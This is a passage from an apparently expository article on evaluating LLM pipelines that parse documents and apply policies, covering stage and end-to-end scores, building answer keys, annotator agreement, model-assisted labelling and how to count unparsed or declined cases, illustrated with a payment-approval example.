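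The shares may also mix failed repairs with damage to good answers. Nilayam and colleagues report that under 2% of all changes were to answers that were already right, but their accuracy figures suggest a higher share. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its answers to graduate-level science questions, it changed 126 of about 580, and about 43 of the new answers were right. If nearly all 126 had started out wrong, accuracy would have risen by about seven points, but it fell by two. Answers that the scoring program could not read may explain part of the gap.

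The study covers questions with one short correct answer and does not include a policy check. In mathematics, a wrong answer that passes through unchanged stays wrong, but a policy check can reach the correct decision without detecting a parsing error. For example, it may refuse a payment misread as 15,000 when the true amount, 12,000, should also be refused. We therefore expect c to be higher in many policy systems, but we can't estimate how much higher from this study.

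Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, tested a pipeline closer to the payment system. The model GLM-5.2 decided 60 cases based on consumer complaints about financial companies, audited the decisions and handled escalations. Rahman also ran each case with compressed, missing or conflicting evidence. Among well-formed outputs for these degraded cases, the audit stage always detected the problem and the escalation stage never recovered from it. However, the labels for detection and recovery both came from the model's own outputs, and Rahman ran the experiment only once. A person with access to the original complaint might also recover evidence that the model could not.

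If the later stage is a fixed program, evaluators can measure c by running that program on wrong records. In *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract 76 fields from test records for satellite solar panels. A program then decided at which frequencies to reduce the shaking in a vibration test. Five of eight ordinary extractions contained errors, not counting those from a version of the records with altered units and wording. All five still led to exactly the right result without any safeguards, because the program did not use the affected fields.

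The researchers then planted 16 errors in fields that the program did use. Two left the result unchanged, one stopped the program from running, and the other 13 had large effects. For instance, reading a vibration limit of 65 g as 650 g left the panels unprotected at some frequencies. So with the same program, c was 1 for the five natural misreadings and about 0.13 for the planted ones. Both samples are small, but they show why a value of c measured with one parser may not hold for another.

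### One system, six scores

Scores for a single system can also differ widely because they measure different things. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *Policy-as-Skill*, compared 13 methods on 600 policy tasks, such as checking compliance and classifying risks. One version of their system retrieves the relevant policy text, lets a Gemma 4 model decide and then validates the citations and the audit record. It received these scores:

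| Measure | What it measures | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact accuracy | Share of decisions that match the reference decision | 0.538 |
| Macro-F1 | Average F1 across the types of decision, with equal weight for each | 0.346 |
| Review F1 | How well the system picks the cases that need a person | 0.854 |
| Citation precision | Share of citations that refer to retrieved text | 1.000 |
| Policy-reference recall | Share of the expected policy references that the system finds | 0.984 |
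| Audit completeness | Share of the required audit fields that the system fills in | 1.000 |

The system nearly always finds the right policy but decides only about half of the cases correctly, so most of its mistakes probably arise after retrieval. The scores do not show whether the model misreads the case or misapplies the policy, because it reads the case and applies the policy in one step.

The review score is less impressive than it looks. According to the reference answers, 453 of the 600 cases need a person, so a system that sent every case to a person would have an F1 of 0.86.

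Another version adds fixed rules that can overrule the model. Accuracy rises to 0.612, but macro-F1 falls to 0.306. The rules changed 401 decisions. They corrected 181, made 137 correct decisions wrong, and replaced one wrong answer with another in the remaining 83. Accuracy reflects only the net gain of 44 correct decisions, so it doesn't show that the rules introduced 137 errors.

Most of the gain came from 150 tasks about conflicts between policies, where accuracy rose from 0.407 to 1.000. The reference decision for all of them was "needs review", so a system that always escalated would get a perfect score on these tasks. On the other 450 tasks, the rules lowered accuracy from 0.582 to 0.482.

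Combining the scores into one index does not solve the problem. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tried 286 sets of weights. The version of their system with fixed rules came first in 35.1% of them, the version without in 30.8% and a simple keyword search in 33.9%, although the keyword search decided only 28.5% of cases correctly. The policies were simplified or invented, one expert set the reference labels, and the developers had studied the same tasks while building the system, so the system could do worse on new cases.

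### What end-to-end scores catch

End-to-end scores are still necessary because they measure what users experience. A correct case record does not help a supplier whose payment does not arrive. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends end-to-end tests for overall quality and component tests for finding faults, and warns that component tests may miss problems in how the parts work together.

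Stage scores can be poor guides to how well the whole pipeline performs. A common shortcut multiplies the accuracies of the stages, which sets c to zero in the formula above. *Atlas* (2026) compared this shortcut with measured accuracy for systems that retrieve documents before answering. The rank correlation between the two was 0.295 for the simplest system and 0.068 for the most complex, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. None of the shortcut's top five configurations was among the five best in practice.

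Information can also disappear between stages even when each stage follows its instructions. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, split mathematics problems across several calls to the same model. In one arrangement, each stage received only the previous stage's output; in the other, it also received the original problem. With four stages, gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% of 200 problems when stages received only the previous output and 55.5% when they also received the original problem. A single call solved 79.5%.

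The loss came largely from what the opening stage passed on. It was instructed to provide the numerical quantities and the question, but not the relationships between the quantities. In a similar three-stage pipeline, requesting the relationships as well cut the loss from 36.5 points to 7.0. Checking whether the opening stage listed the quantities correctly would not have revealed the problem.

The payment system could fail in the same way. An e-mail might read, "Please pay Northgate Printing $12,400. Joan Moreau and Sam Okafor approve, provided the total stays under $12,000." The case record has fields only for the amount, the recipient and the approvers, so it leaves out the condition. If annotators fill in the same three fields, their reference record matches the parser's, and the policy check correctly allows a payment with two approvers. Both stages score perfectly, but the payment goes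 out without valid approval. An end-to-end test would catch the mistake if its reference decision came from the e-mail.

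## Building an answer key for each stage

To score the stages separately, evaluators need correct answers for both. For each case, the answer key holds a **reference record**, the case record that annotators agree is correct, and a **reference decision**, the decision that the policy requires. It also names the clause that justifies the decision, because a system can reach the right decision for the wrong reason. For example, a system could correctly deny the Northgate payment, but only because it mistook the printer for an unknown supplier.

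Tax researchers already have such a key in SARA. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) describes it as the most widely used dataset in tax law and says that people translated both its rules and its cases into logic. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) notes that the translated cases all refer to one manual translation of the statutes. Researchers can therefore test how well a model reads a case while the law stays fixed. The answer key for *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a test of decisions under written rules, also gives the status of each condition and links the decision to its evidence and rules.

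### One payment request with all its labels

The key's full entry for the Northgate e-mail, which asks for $12,400 with one approval, would look like this:

| Part of the key | Label | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount | 12,400 dollars | "$12,400" |
| Recipient | Northgate Printing | "pay Northgate Printing" |
| Approvers | Joan Moreau | "Joan Moreau has approved it" |
| Is the amount over $10,000? | Yes | Amount field |
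| Are there at least two approvers? | No | Approvers field |
| Reference decision | Deny | The two answers above |
| Clause | A payment over $10,000 needs a second approver | Finance policy, version 1 |

The quotations let a second annotator check a label quickly and spot any value the e-mail doesn't support, such as an approver nobody mentioned.

### The order of work

The labels are most useful if people produce them in this order:

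1. Annotators fill in the records from the raw cases without seeing any system output.
2. The people responsible for the policy settle what each clause means.
3. Someone applies the settled policy to each reference record and writes down the decision.
4. Another person, who has not seen the records, decides each case directly from the raw text.

Settling the policy early prevents annotators from each inventing their own version of it. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) audited the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Cao checked whether each clause covers the situation, deals with edge cases and combines clearly with other clauses, and whether it relies on unstated assumptions. The audit found 17 ambiguities in the policy text before anyone looked at how agents behaved. The same checks would find several gaps in the payment policy.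 Its single rule does not specify whether two $6,000 payments for one invoice count as one payment, or whether people may approve their own requests.

The decisions in the answer key should not come from the policy check that the key will test. If that check had the threshold wrongly encoded as 100,000, the key would list "allow" for the Northgate request, and the check's wrong decision to allow it would be scored as correct.

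The direct decisions test the key itself. When one of them differs from the decision derived from the record, there are three likely explanations:

| E-mail about a $12,400 payment | Derived decision | Direct decision | Explanation | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Joan Moreau and Sam Okafor approve, provided the total stays under $12,000" | Allow | Deny | The record has no field for conditions | Add the field and label it in every record |
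| "Joan Moreau approves, and so does her assistant on her behalf" | Allow | Deny | The policy does not say whether an assistant counts | Clarify the policy |
| "Joan Moreau has approved it. Copying in Sam Okafor" | Allow | Deny | The annotator listed Okafor as an approver | Correct the record |

People who decide directly should also ignore any verdict in the text, such as "this is within policy" in the payment system. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) gives legal experts the same instruction when they judge whether technical documents comply with the European Union's AI Act. A second annotator still has to check the records, because the derived and direct decisions can agree even when a record is wrong. For example, a misread amount may leave the decision unchanged.

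### Cases without a single right label

An e-mail can have several acceptable records. "Northgate", "Northgate Printing" and the company's full legal name may all identify the recipient, so the key should list them or include a rule for comparing them. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting structured data, attaches a comparison rule to each field: identifiers must match exactly, free text must match in meaning, and amounts may differ by 0.1%. That tolerance would be unsafe near the payment threshold, because $9,996 and $10,005 differ by less than 0.1% but only the larger needs a second approver.

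Sometimes the acceptable records lead to different decisions. For example, the line "Approved: Joan Moreau, finance director" could name one person or two, and a $12,400 payment complies only if it names two. Annotators should then keep both records, and the company has to specify what the system should do with an unclear e-mail. Escalating it to a person seems the obvious choice.

Facts the source leaves out need a label too, because an empty cell could also mean that the annotator forgot the field. In *ExtractBench*, a field can have a value, be explicitly empty or be missing from the output, so evaluators can tell whether a model overlooked an amount or invented one. Annotators also have to avoid inventing facts. Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) told the annotators of *DRIP-R*, a benchmark of ambiguous retail returns, not to assume anything the task did not state.

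The policy determines how a missing fact affects the decision. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), which covers international accounting standards, counts a disclosure missing from the passage as non-compliance. *Evidence-Grounded Constraint Checking in Construction Documents* (2026) instead keeps "missing" separate from "violated". The payment policy could reasonably use both conventions. If the e-mail for a large payment names no approver, it lacks the required approval, so the system should deny the payment. Escalation makes more sense when the e-mail gives no amount, because the system can't tell whether the rule applies.

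Experts may also read the same policy differently. Borkakoty and colleagues asked three experts which of seven outcomes an agent could plausibly choose for each of ten return requests under Amazon's policy. The experts considered 4.1 outcomes plausible on average. Their exact agreement was only 0.10, and their overlap, the number of shared choices divided by the number of all choices, was 0.46. The benchmark's designers picked ambiguous requests on purpose, so ordinary cases should produce less disagreement. For requests like these, a key with a set of acceptable decisions reflects expert judgment more accurately than one with a single answer.

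An answer key that accepts only one answer can distort scores when the policy is ambiguous. In Cao's audit, seven of 50 airline tasks depended on ambiguous clauses, and three models completed 37% of their attempts at these tasks, compared with 51% on the others. Leaving out the seven tasks raised GPT-5's overall score from 60.0% to 64.5% but raised the other two models' scores by less than one point. In one attempt, GPT-5 took both actions that the key required but scored zero because it had first changed the customer's flight, which is necessary under a stricter reading of the policy.

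Cao distinguishes these loopholes from annotation conflicts, in which the key contradicts the policy on any reading and needs a new label. Fixing a loophole requires a clearer policy or several accepted answers. Both problems are common in the airline test. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* describes a cleaned version of the original test that keeps only 26 of the 50 tasks. A later release, τ³-bench, revised 29 of the 50, but Cao found that it fixed individual tasks and did not change the policy. As a result, two tasks that depend on the same clause now have opposite answers.

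When an answer key contradicts the written policy, *PolicyBank* (2026) treats the key as evidence of what the organisation really requires. For example, if accountants kept denying pairs of $6,000 payments for one invoice, the finance policy probably needs a sentence about split payments.

Policies also change, so each reference decision needs a version number. If the company raised its threshold to $14,000, the Northgate record would stay the same, but the decision would change from deny to allow. The company could update all its decisions without rereading any e-mails. But if the new policy treated first-time suppliers differently, annotators would have to reread the e-mails to fill in a new field. The construction project versions its rule files and stores a hash of each source document (a short code that changes if the document does), so reviewers know which text and rules a decision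 refers to.

### Three recent keys

Agreement between annotators is the usual evidence that a key is reliable, but two people can agree often by chance when most cases have the same label. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each mark 100 of 1,000 payment requests as violations, and their marks overlap on 80. They agree on those 80 and on the 880 requests that neither marked, so their observed agreement is 0.96. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and κ is 0.14 / 0.18, or about 0.78.

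Correcting for chance agreement can lower κ sharply when one label dominates. For a binary label on Danish test items in *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), all three annotators agreed 84% of the time, but a version of κ for several annotators was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero. Another measure, less affected by how common each label is, was 0.88. Companies with few violations should therefore publish raw agreement beside κ. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) also recommends confidence intervals and an analysis of where annotators disagree.

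Datla and colleagues built an answer key for Policy-to-Tests, their system for turning policy documents into executable rules. Two people labelled each passage independently, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. Before starting, the raters practised on 30 items, and 5% of their later assignments were hidden items with known answers, which would reveal any drift in their standards. The raters agreed well on whether a passage contained a rule and less well on the hazard the rule addresses.

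Sedigin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe a system that extracts rules from companies' guideline documents. They had no reference answers for their 120 documents, so they relied largely on automatic scores, including those of an LLM judge that approves extracted rules or sends them to a person. To test the judge, experts labelled 300 rules without seeing its verdicts. This test measures how often the judge agrees with the experts, but not how often the experts would agree with each other. It also provides little information about rules the system failed to extract, since the judge never saw them.

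In *Logical AI OS*, Yuan (2026) tested a program that uses fixed rules to find explicit requests, such as a maximum length, in Chinese prompts. A Claude model wrote two reading exams, and a GPT model labelled them independently as the second annotator. No person labelled the exams, and Claude had also helped to build the program.

| Project | What the key covers | Who labelled it | Size | Agreement |
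| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy-to-Tests | Rules in policy documents | Two people and a senior reviewer | 427 rules | κ = 0.83 for finding rules, 0.64 for hazards |
| SAGE | Whether extracted rules deserve approval | Human experts | 300 rules | 93.3% between judge and experts, κ = 0.81 |
| Logical AI OS | Requests in prompts | Claude and GPT | 125 and 115 sentences | About 90% and 100% on newly phrased requests |

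Policy-to-Tests and SAGE deal with reading policies, and only Yuan's exams test the reading of individual cases. None of the three answer keys pairs reference records with reference decisions, so a company could reuse their procedures but would need a different structure for its own key.

### Agreement as a ceiling

Yuan treats the agreement between the two models as a ceiling and divides the program's score by it. On the earlier exam, the program found 22 of 35 newly phrased requests, or 63%. Dividing by a ceiling of about 90% raised this to about 70%. On the later exam, it found 32 of 38, or 84%, and the ceiling of about 100% left the score unchanged. Both results fell short of the 85% target.

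This adjustment accounts for sentences that are unclear even to careful readers. However, a system's adjusted score also rises when its annotators agree less, so poor labelling can inflate it. Yuan warns that the ceiling is only a working reference and that a system may exceed it.

In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulations to show that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two simulated annotators labelled the same test items with some randomness, and a model learned from 1,000 other labels, half from each annotator. The annotators reached an average F1 of 0.58 against each other, while the model reached 0.67 against them because it had learned the pattern behind the labels without copying the random errors.

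The payment system could exceed the ceiling in the same way. If two annotators each misread a different, random 5% of e-mails, they would agree on about 90% of records. A perfect parser would match either annotator on 95%, which is above the "ceiling". It is better to have a third person settle the disagreements, score the system against the settled key, and report the annotators' agreement separately.

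### Keys that a model helped to write

An answer key made by having people correct the parser's records is circular, because it contains any parser mistake that the reviewers miss. Suppose the parser misreads 30 of 1,000 e-mails and reviewers catch 20 of the mistakes. The other ten enter the key as correct answers, so the parser's measured accuracy is 98% instead of 97%. The decisions derived from those ten records may also be wrong, in which case the system is scored as correct for making the wrong decision.

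Reviewers can miss far more than that. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labeled themes in excerpts from community conversations, with or without suggestions from a model. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of people who worked unaided and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators also chose rose from 8% to 38% when the labels came pre-selected, so high agreement can be a sign of circularity. The suggestions did not save time, although rating them may account for part of the extra time.

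Themes are more subjective than payment amounts, and the annotators were not experts, so we expect a smaller effect on an amount field. Approvals are more open to influence than amounts. A reviewer who sees "Sam Okafor" already listed as an approver may accept "Sam is fine with this" as an approval more readily than someone who starts with an empty field.

Some published keys rely more on models. Three LLMs labelled the passages in *IFRS Compliance Verification*. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for business documents, accepts a value as a candidate answer if every extraction system in a pool agrees on it. This saves much work on long documents, but a misreading shared by all the systems, such as 12.40 for the German "12.400", would enter the key.

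Circularity can also be hard to see. The gold sets of Datla and colleagues contain 51, 117, 77 and 140 rules for four documents, the same numbers of unique rules that their system extracted. People working independently would be unlikely to reach the same four totals, so the annotators may have started from the system's output.

Using a different model to build the answer key reduces the problem. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) found that using a different model family, combined with explicit links to the source documents, helped its evaluation withstand a test for circularity. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends human annotators as the safeguard.

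Another option is to start with the record and generate the document from it, which provides a key without anyone having to read the document. *VAREX* (2026) writes known values into forms and checks that each value appears in the result. After excluding 610 doubtful fields, it estimates that about 98.5% of the key is correct. Free text is harder to generate reliably. When *LLMStructBench* (2026) generated e-mails from complex records, the e-mails often left out crucial values. Generated e-mails may also be clearer than the ones a finance office receives.

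### Full labelling or a sample

Careful labelling takes a lot of time. Datla and colleagues estimate that an experienced annotator needs five to eight minutes per rule, which comes to 36 to 57 hours for 427 rules, not counting a second rater or a reviewer. If each payment record took three minutes, two annotators labelling the same 1,000 requests would need 100 hours in total.

Annotators can save time by labeling only the requests on which two parsers differ and a random sample of the rest. Suppose a second parser, built on a different model, differs from the payment system's parser on 60 of the 1,000 requests. Annotators label those 60 and a random 200 of the other 940, which takes 26 hours. They find that the system's parser misread 40 of the 60 and two of the 200. Two errors in 200 correspond to about nine in 940, so the parser misread roughly 49 of the 1,000 requests, or 4.9%.

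Both parts of the plan are necessary. Labeling only the disputed cases would miss the nine or so errors that the two parsers share. Pooling the labels without weighting them would give an error rate of 42 in 260, or 16%, which is too high because disputed cases are overrepresented. With 95% confidence, the 940 undisputed requests contain between two and 30 errors, for an overall error rate between 4.2% and 7.0%. Annotators should receive the two groups mixed together so that they do not know which requests are disputed.

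Full labelling is worthwhile when people will reuse the test set. For *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that deal with emotional customers, reviewers checked all 580 tasks by hand in addition to the automatic checks and found 101 that needed correction. A random sample of 100 tasks would have shown that about 17% were faulty, but would have left about 84 faulty tasks in the benchmark. A sample is usually enough for a company that only wants to know whether its parser or its rules need work. However, 200 random requests would include only about 20 violations, so the company may have to add more violations to the sample.

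## Scoring the parsing stage and counting what it could not read

Once evaluators have reference records, they can score the parsing stage without looking at any decision. They compare each case record with its reference record and count what matches. They can count matches in several ways, and the choice can change which of two parsers scores better.

### Four measures on six e-mails

Suppose the company tests two parsers, A and B, on six payment e-mails. As before, a payment over $10,000 needs a second approver.

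| E-mail | Reference record | Parser A | Parser B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12,400; Northgate Printing; Moreau | Correct | Amount: 1,240 |
| 2 | 800; Alder Supplies; Okafor | Recipient: Alder Services | Correct |
| 3 | 15,000; Brightwell; Moreau and Okafor | Correct | Approvers: Moreau only |
| 4 | 2,300; Corran Cleaning; Moreau | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | 11,000; Delmont Freight; Okafor | Correct | Approvers: Okafor and Moreau |
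| 6 | 6,500; Eastway IT; Moreau | Output breaks off, nothing usable | Correct |

E-mail 6 is an **unparsed case** for parser A. The measures below count all three of its fields as wrong.

| Measure | What it measures | Parser A | Parser B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid format | Share of outputs that have the required fields in the required form | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| Field accuracy | Share of fields that match the reference | 14/18 ≈ 0.78 | 15/18 ≈ 0.83 |
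| Exact match | Share of records in which every field matches | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Deciding-field accuracy | Share of records in which the amount and the approvers both match | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 | 3/6 = 0.50 |

Parser B does better on valid format and field accuracy, and parser A does better on the other two measures. Parser A has four wrong fields and parser B has three, but three of parser A's are in one e-mail, so its errors affect fewer records. Parser B's errors affect three records.

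Each of parser B's errors changes a decision. The system would allow the payments in e-mails 1 and 5, which lack a second approver, and deny the payment in e-mail 3, which has one. With parser A, the system would decide five requests correctly and leave the sixth undecided. If parser A had also misnamed the suppliers in e-mails 3 and 4, its exact match would drop to 0.33, below parser B's, but the system's decisions would stay the same.

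Exact match is the quantity a in the formula for end-to-end accuracy. If deciding-field accuracy is much higher than exact match, many of the wrong records have errors only in fields the rule ignores.

Field accuracy is most useful when evaluators report it for each field. Parser A gets the recipient right in four of six e-mails and the other two fields right in five. Parser B gets every recipient right but only four of six lists of approvers, so its developers should start with the description of the approvers field.

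Deciding-field accuracy leaves out the recipient, so it would not show that Alder Services is about to receive $800 that the company owes to Alder Supplies. It also depends on the policy. If a new rule treated first-time suppliers differently, the recipient would become a deciding field, and parser A's score would fall from 0.83 to 0.67 even though the parser had not changed.

### Valid format and correct content

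Valid format takes the least work to compute of the four measures, because a program can check it without a reference record. It is also the easiest to get a perfect score on, since software can restrict a model's output to a fixed template during generation.

Habib and colleagues measured the effect of such a restriction. Their system turns sentences from requirement documents into access-control rules. It reads policies rather than cases, but the same comparison would work for e-mails. They ran one model with one prompt on 714 sentences, with and without the restriction. Without it, 32 outputs (4.5%) were unusable, mostly because a part was missing or of the wrong kind. Every output was usable with the restriction, and exact match rose from 44.1% to 44.5%, or about three sentences. Repeated runs on 234 of the sentences differed by up to two sentences, so that rise could easily be noise.

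The remaining mistakes were errors of meaning, which Habib and colleagues found in 31 of the well-formed outputs. In 18 of these, the model reduced a permission or a duty to a statement about what the system contains, and in four it dropped a condition.

Structural checks miss errors of this kind. In one test, researchers altered 120 correct rules so that each gave access to something broader than its sentence allowed, such as a patient's whole record instead of an identifier. An earlier system's structural checks found 11 of them. A second model call found 109 by comparing each rule, rewritten as an English sentence, with the source. The payment system could use the same method by turning parser B's first record back into "Joan Moreau approved a payment of $1,240 to Northgate Printing" and asking a model whether the e-mail says so.

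Output can have a valid format but mostly wrong or missing content. In one domain of *ExtractBench*, which tests extraction from PDF files, models produced valid output 90% of the time but passed only 12.5% of the tests. *VAREX* describes small models that return the correct structure with most fields empty. One model family left 52% of fields empty at 800 million parameters and 27% at two billion. If the schema makes its fields optional, an empty record still has a valid format.

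Format can also be the main obstacle. None of the frontier models that *ExtractBench* tested in early 2026 produced valid output on a financial reporting schema with 369 fields. In *VAREX*, format failures outweighed reading errors in models with fewer than about two to four billion parameters. Some of those models copied the schema instead of filling it in, and others put the correct values inside a copy of the schema, where the scoring program did not accept them. A low exact-match score should therefore be reported with the valid-format score, because failing to read the document and failing to follow the template need different fixes.

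### When exact match is too strict

Exact match has the opposite weakness and rejects records that are correct. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes invented content from harmless differences in format. In its examples, a model wrote "American country music artist" although the source did not contain the word "American". The model also left the prefix "ISBN:" off a book's ISBN, which lost no information, but exact match penalised both outputs.

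Exact matching can reject many faithful outputs. Habib and colleagues checked every output against its source sentence and judged 95.7% of them faithful, but only 44.5% exactly matched the annotator's version. Many differences were matters of convention, such as `appointment_detail` instead of `appointment_details`. The faithful outputs include some with a minor problem, such as a name that is slightly too general. The share with no problem was 77.0%.

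The choice of measure also changed which system ranked higher. On 54 sentences about a conference-management system, a simpler extractor was given the correct rule type for each sentence and a prompt with examples that followed the annotator's conventions. It matched the annotator 74.1% of the time, against 29.6% for the new system. When the researchers compared the outputs with the sentences instead, they found that 79.6% of the simpler extractor's outputs were faithful, against 100% of the new system's.

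Faithfulness takes more work to measure, and the result depends on who does the marking. Here the developers marked their own system with help from an LLM, but without seeing which system had produced each output. For amounts and dates, exact match is probably good enough after removing formatting such as currency signs and thousands separators. Names and free text need to be checked against the accepted variants in the answer key or by a human reader.

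### A success score that the model awards itself

Rahman's experiment with consumer complaints shows that a pipeline's format can improve while its evidence gets worse. Each of the 60 cases went through the decision, audit and escalation stages in four versions, for a total of 720 planned calls. Seven calls failed for technical reasons. The table combines the three stages.

| Evidence in the case | Outputs | Valid format | Counted as successful |
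| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 177 | 85 (48%) | 85 (48%) |
| Compressed, with details lost | 180 | 142 (79%) | 0 |
| Partly missing | 180 | 108 (60%) | 0 |
| Conflicting | 176 | 135 (77%) | 0 |

A team that checked only whether outputs were in a valid format would have concluded that the pipeline worked better on damaged evidence. Rahman suggests that a model with less to report may follow the format more easily, but did not test this. There was also much room for improvement, because an unusually high share of outputs, more than half, were unusable even on complete evidence. For partly missing evidence, the increase at each stage was small enough to be due to chance.

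The success column is much weaker evidence. An output counted as successful if it had a valid format and the model had entered a positive value in a field called `validity_judgment`. No one checked the decisions against a correct answer. All 85 well-formed outputs on complete evidence contained a positive judgment, while none of the 385 on damaged evidence did.

Such a clean split suggests that the field recorded whether the model had detected a problem with the evidence. If so, the fall to zero may be desirable. A finance office would want the system to flag a request whose second page is missing, but this rule would score the flag as a failure. It would also score a wrong decision on complete evidence as a success whenever the model endorsed it. Rahman's second indicator, whether the evidence was adequate, also came from the model, so its agreement with the first is little further evidence.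 Rahman acknowledges that independent judges would have to check these labels.

The format result does not have this problem, because a program checked the format and the researcher knew which evidence was damaged. It is enough to show that valid format is weak evidence of the quality of what goes into a record. The success score has the same flaw as using parser B to check its own record of the Northgate payment.

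### Weighting errors by severity

Field accuracy weights all errors equally, so a misspelled supplier name lowers the score as much as a missing digit in the amount. On a long document, one wrong digit hardly affects the score. Deciding-field accuracy solves this for a single known rule, but many documents serve several purposes.

Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParseBench-2*, instead assign a severity to each type of error. Their benchmark covers an earlier step than the payment parser, the conversion of page images into text, tables and forms. The severity levels carry over easily to payment records:

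| Severity | Required drop on a 100-point scale | Example from the payment system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical: could mislead a reader | At least 10 | $12,400 recorded as 1,240 |
| Major: leaves a visible gap | At least 5 | Recipient left empty |
| Minor: keeps the meaning | 1 to 25 | "Northgate Prnting" |
| Benign: changes only the presentation | None | 12400 instead of 12,400 |

The researchers then introduced single changes of each type into correct outputs and checked whether the score fell by the required amount. Coding agents revised the scoring programs until the programs met more of these targets, and people reviewed the revisions.

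A page's score is the lower of a measure of how much content the parser recovered and a cap that starts at 1 and falls by a penalty for each detected error. Suppose an invoice has 40 fields, and the company sets a penalty of 0.5 for a critical error and 0.01 for a minor one. If the parser misreads one amount, which is a critical error, field accuracy is 0.975 but the cap is 0.5, so the invoice scores 0.5. If the parser instead misspells four descriptions, which are minor errors, field accuracy is 0.90 and the cap is 0.96, so the invoice scores 0.90, higher than in the first case despite the lower field accuracy.

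Doulcet and colleagues give a real example in which one product added a table of percentages that was not on the page and another reproduced the page correctly. An older metric gave both outputs 98.6 out of 100, while the new one gave the output with the false table 58.7 and the correct one 100. Asking a language model to compare outputs was less reliable. When both outputs contained errors, the model picked the one with the more severe error in 29% of comparisons.

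The severity levels are the developers' judgment, and the ranges overlap. A metric may deduct up to 25 points for a typo and as few as 10 for a wrong amount, so it could meet every target and still deduct more for the typo. The developers also tested their metrics on the scenarios they had used to build them, which probably inflates the results. They work for LlamaIndex, whose products rank first, second and fourth. They have not yet tested whether the scores predict errors in the software that uses the parsed pages. The method is still useful to a company that writes its own severity list, because *ParseBench-2* reports the detected errors separately and anyone can apply different penalties to them.

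### Three ways to count an unparsed case

Suppose a parser returns nothing usable for 50 of 1,000 requests and reads 931 of the other 950 correctly. Evaluators can report this in three ways:

| Treatment of the 50 unparsed cases | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Exclude them | 931/950 = 98.0% correct |
| Count them as wrong | 931/1,000 = 93.1% correct |
| Report them as a third outcome | 93.1% correct, 1.9% wrong, 5.0% unparsed |

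Readers can calculate the first two results from the third, but not the third from either of them alone. The share of all cases that the parser gets right equals the share it read multiplied by its accuracy on those cases, here 0.95 × 0.98.

Excluding unparsed cases can reverse a comparison. In the test with six e-mails, dropping parser A's unparsed case raises its field accuracy from 14/18 to 14/15, or 0.93, which puts it ahead of parser B. In the access-control study, dropping the 32 unusable outputs would raise the exact-match rate without the format restriction from 44.1% to about 46%, so the restriction would appear to lower the rate. A developer who knows about the exclusion can also raise the score by making the parser leave difficult e-mails unparsed.

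Counting unparsed replies as wrong has little effect on scores if there are few of them. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which vaccines the government pays for. The benchmark excludes replies that its software cannot read, but Epstein also reports scores with them counted as wrong. Claude Fable 5, which had two such replies, would fall from 82.2% to 81.0%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had one, would fall from 74.3% to 73.7%.

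For another model, Qwen 3.8 27B, 67 of 284 replies came back empty. Epstein published no score for it because the questions that did get replies might not be typical. With 24% of the replies missing, the model's accuracy on the full set could lie anywhere in a range of 24 percentage points. Leaving such a model out of a ranking is reasonable, but a company considering it would want to know about the empty replies.

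*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) shows how much leaving out missing cases can hide when there are many of them. The study, which also concerns reading policies, compared two ways of using the same model to turn 372 written access rules into Rego code. One was a single prompt. The other was a pipeline that first split each rule into parts, such as who may do what to which resource, and then wrote and tested the code. The single prompt produced code for 77 rules and the pipeline for 206.

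| | Single prompt | Pipeline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct code | 57 | 187 |
| Faulty code | 20 | 19 |
| No code | 295 | 166 |
| Correct, as a share of rules with code | 74.0% | 90.8% |
| Correct, as a share of all 372 rules | 15.3% | 50.3% |

The two methods produced almost the same number of faulty rules. The main difference is that the pipeline produced 130 more correct ones. Comparing only the rules with code would hide most of this difference.

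All of the single prompt's code compiled, compared with 97.4% of the pipeline's code for the same 77 rules. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute the perfect rate to the single prompt attempting only simpler rules. Their figures give limited support to that explanation. The pipeline was correct on about 91% of the rules that both methods attempted (70 of 77) and about 91% of those that only it attempted (117 of 129). The additional rules were therefore no harder for the pipeline, although the 166 it rejected may have been.

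"Correct" in this study means the code compiled and passed a style check and two kinds of automatic test. The pipeline generated those tests from its own reading of each rule, so a misreading could affect both the code and the tests. The researchers say their measure does not establish that the code means the same as the original rule.

#### Declining to answer

A system may also return a perfectly readable answer that declines to decide. Epstein's answer form has an explicit option for this, so each readable answer is correct, declined or a confident error. Two models from the same round of tests had similar accuracy but made very different numbers of errors:

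| | Correct | Declined | Confident error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8% | 14.7% | 23.5% |
| Mistral Large | 59.6% | 0.0% | 40.4% |

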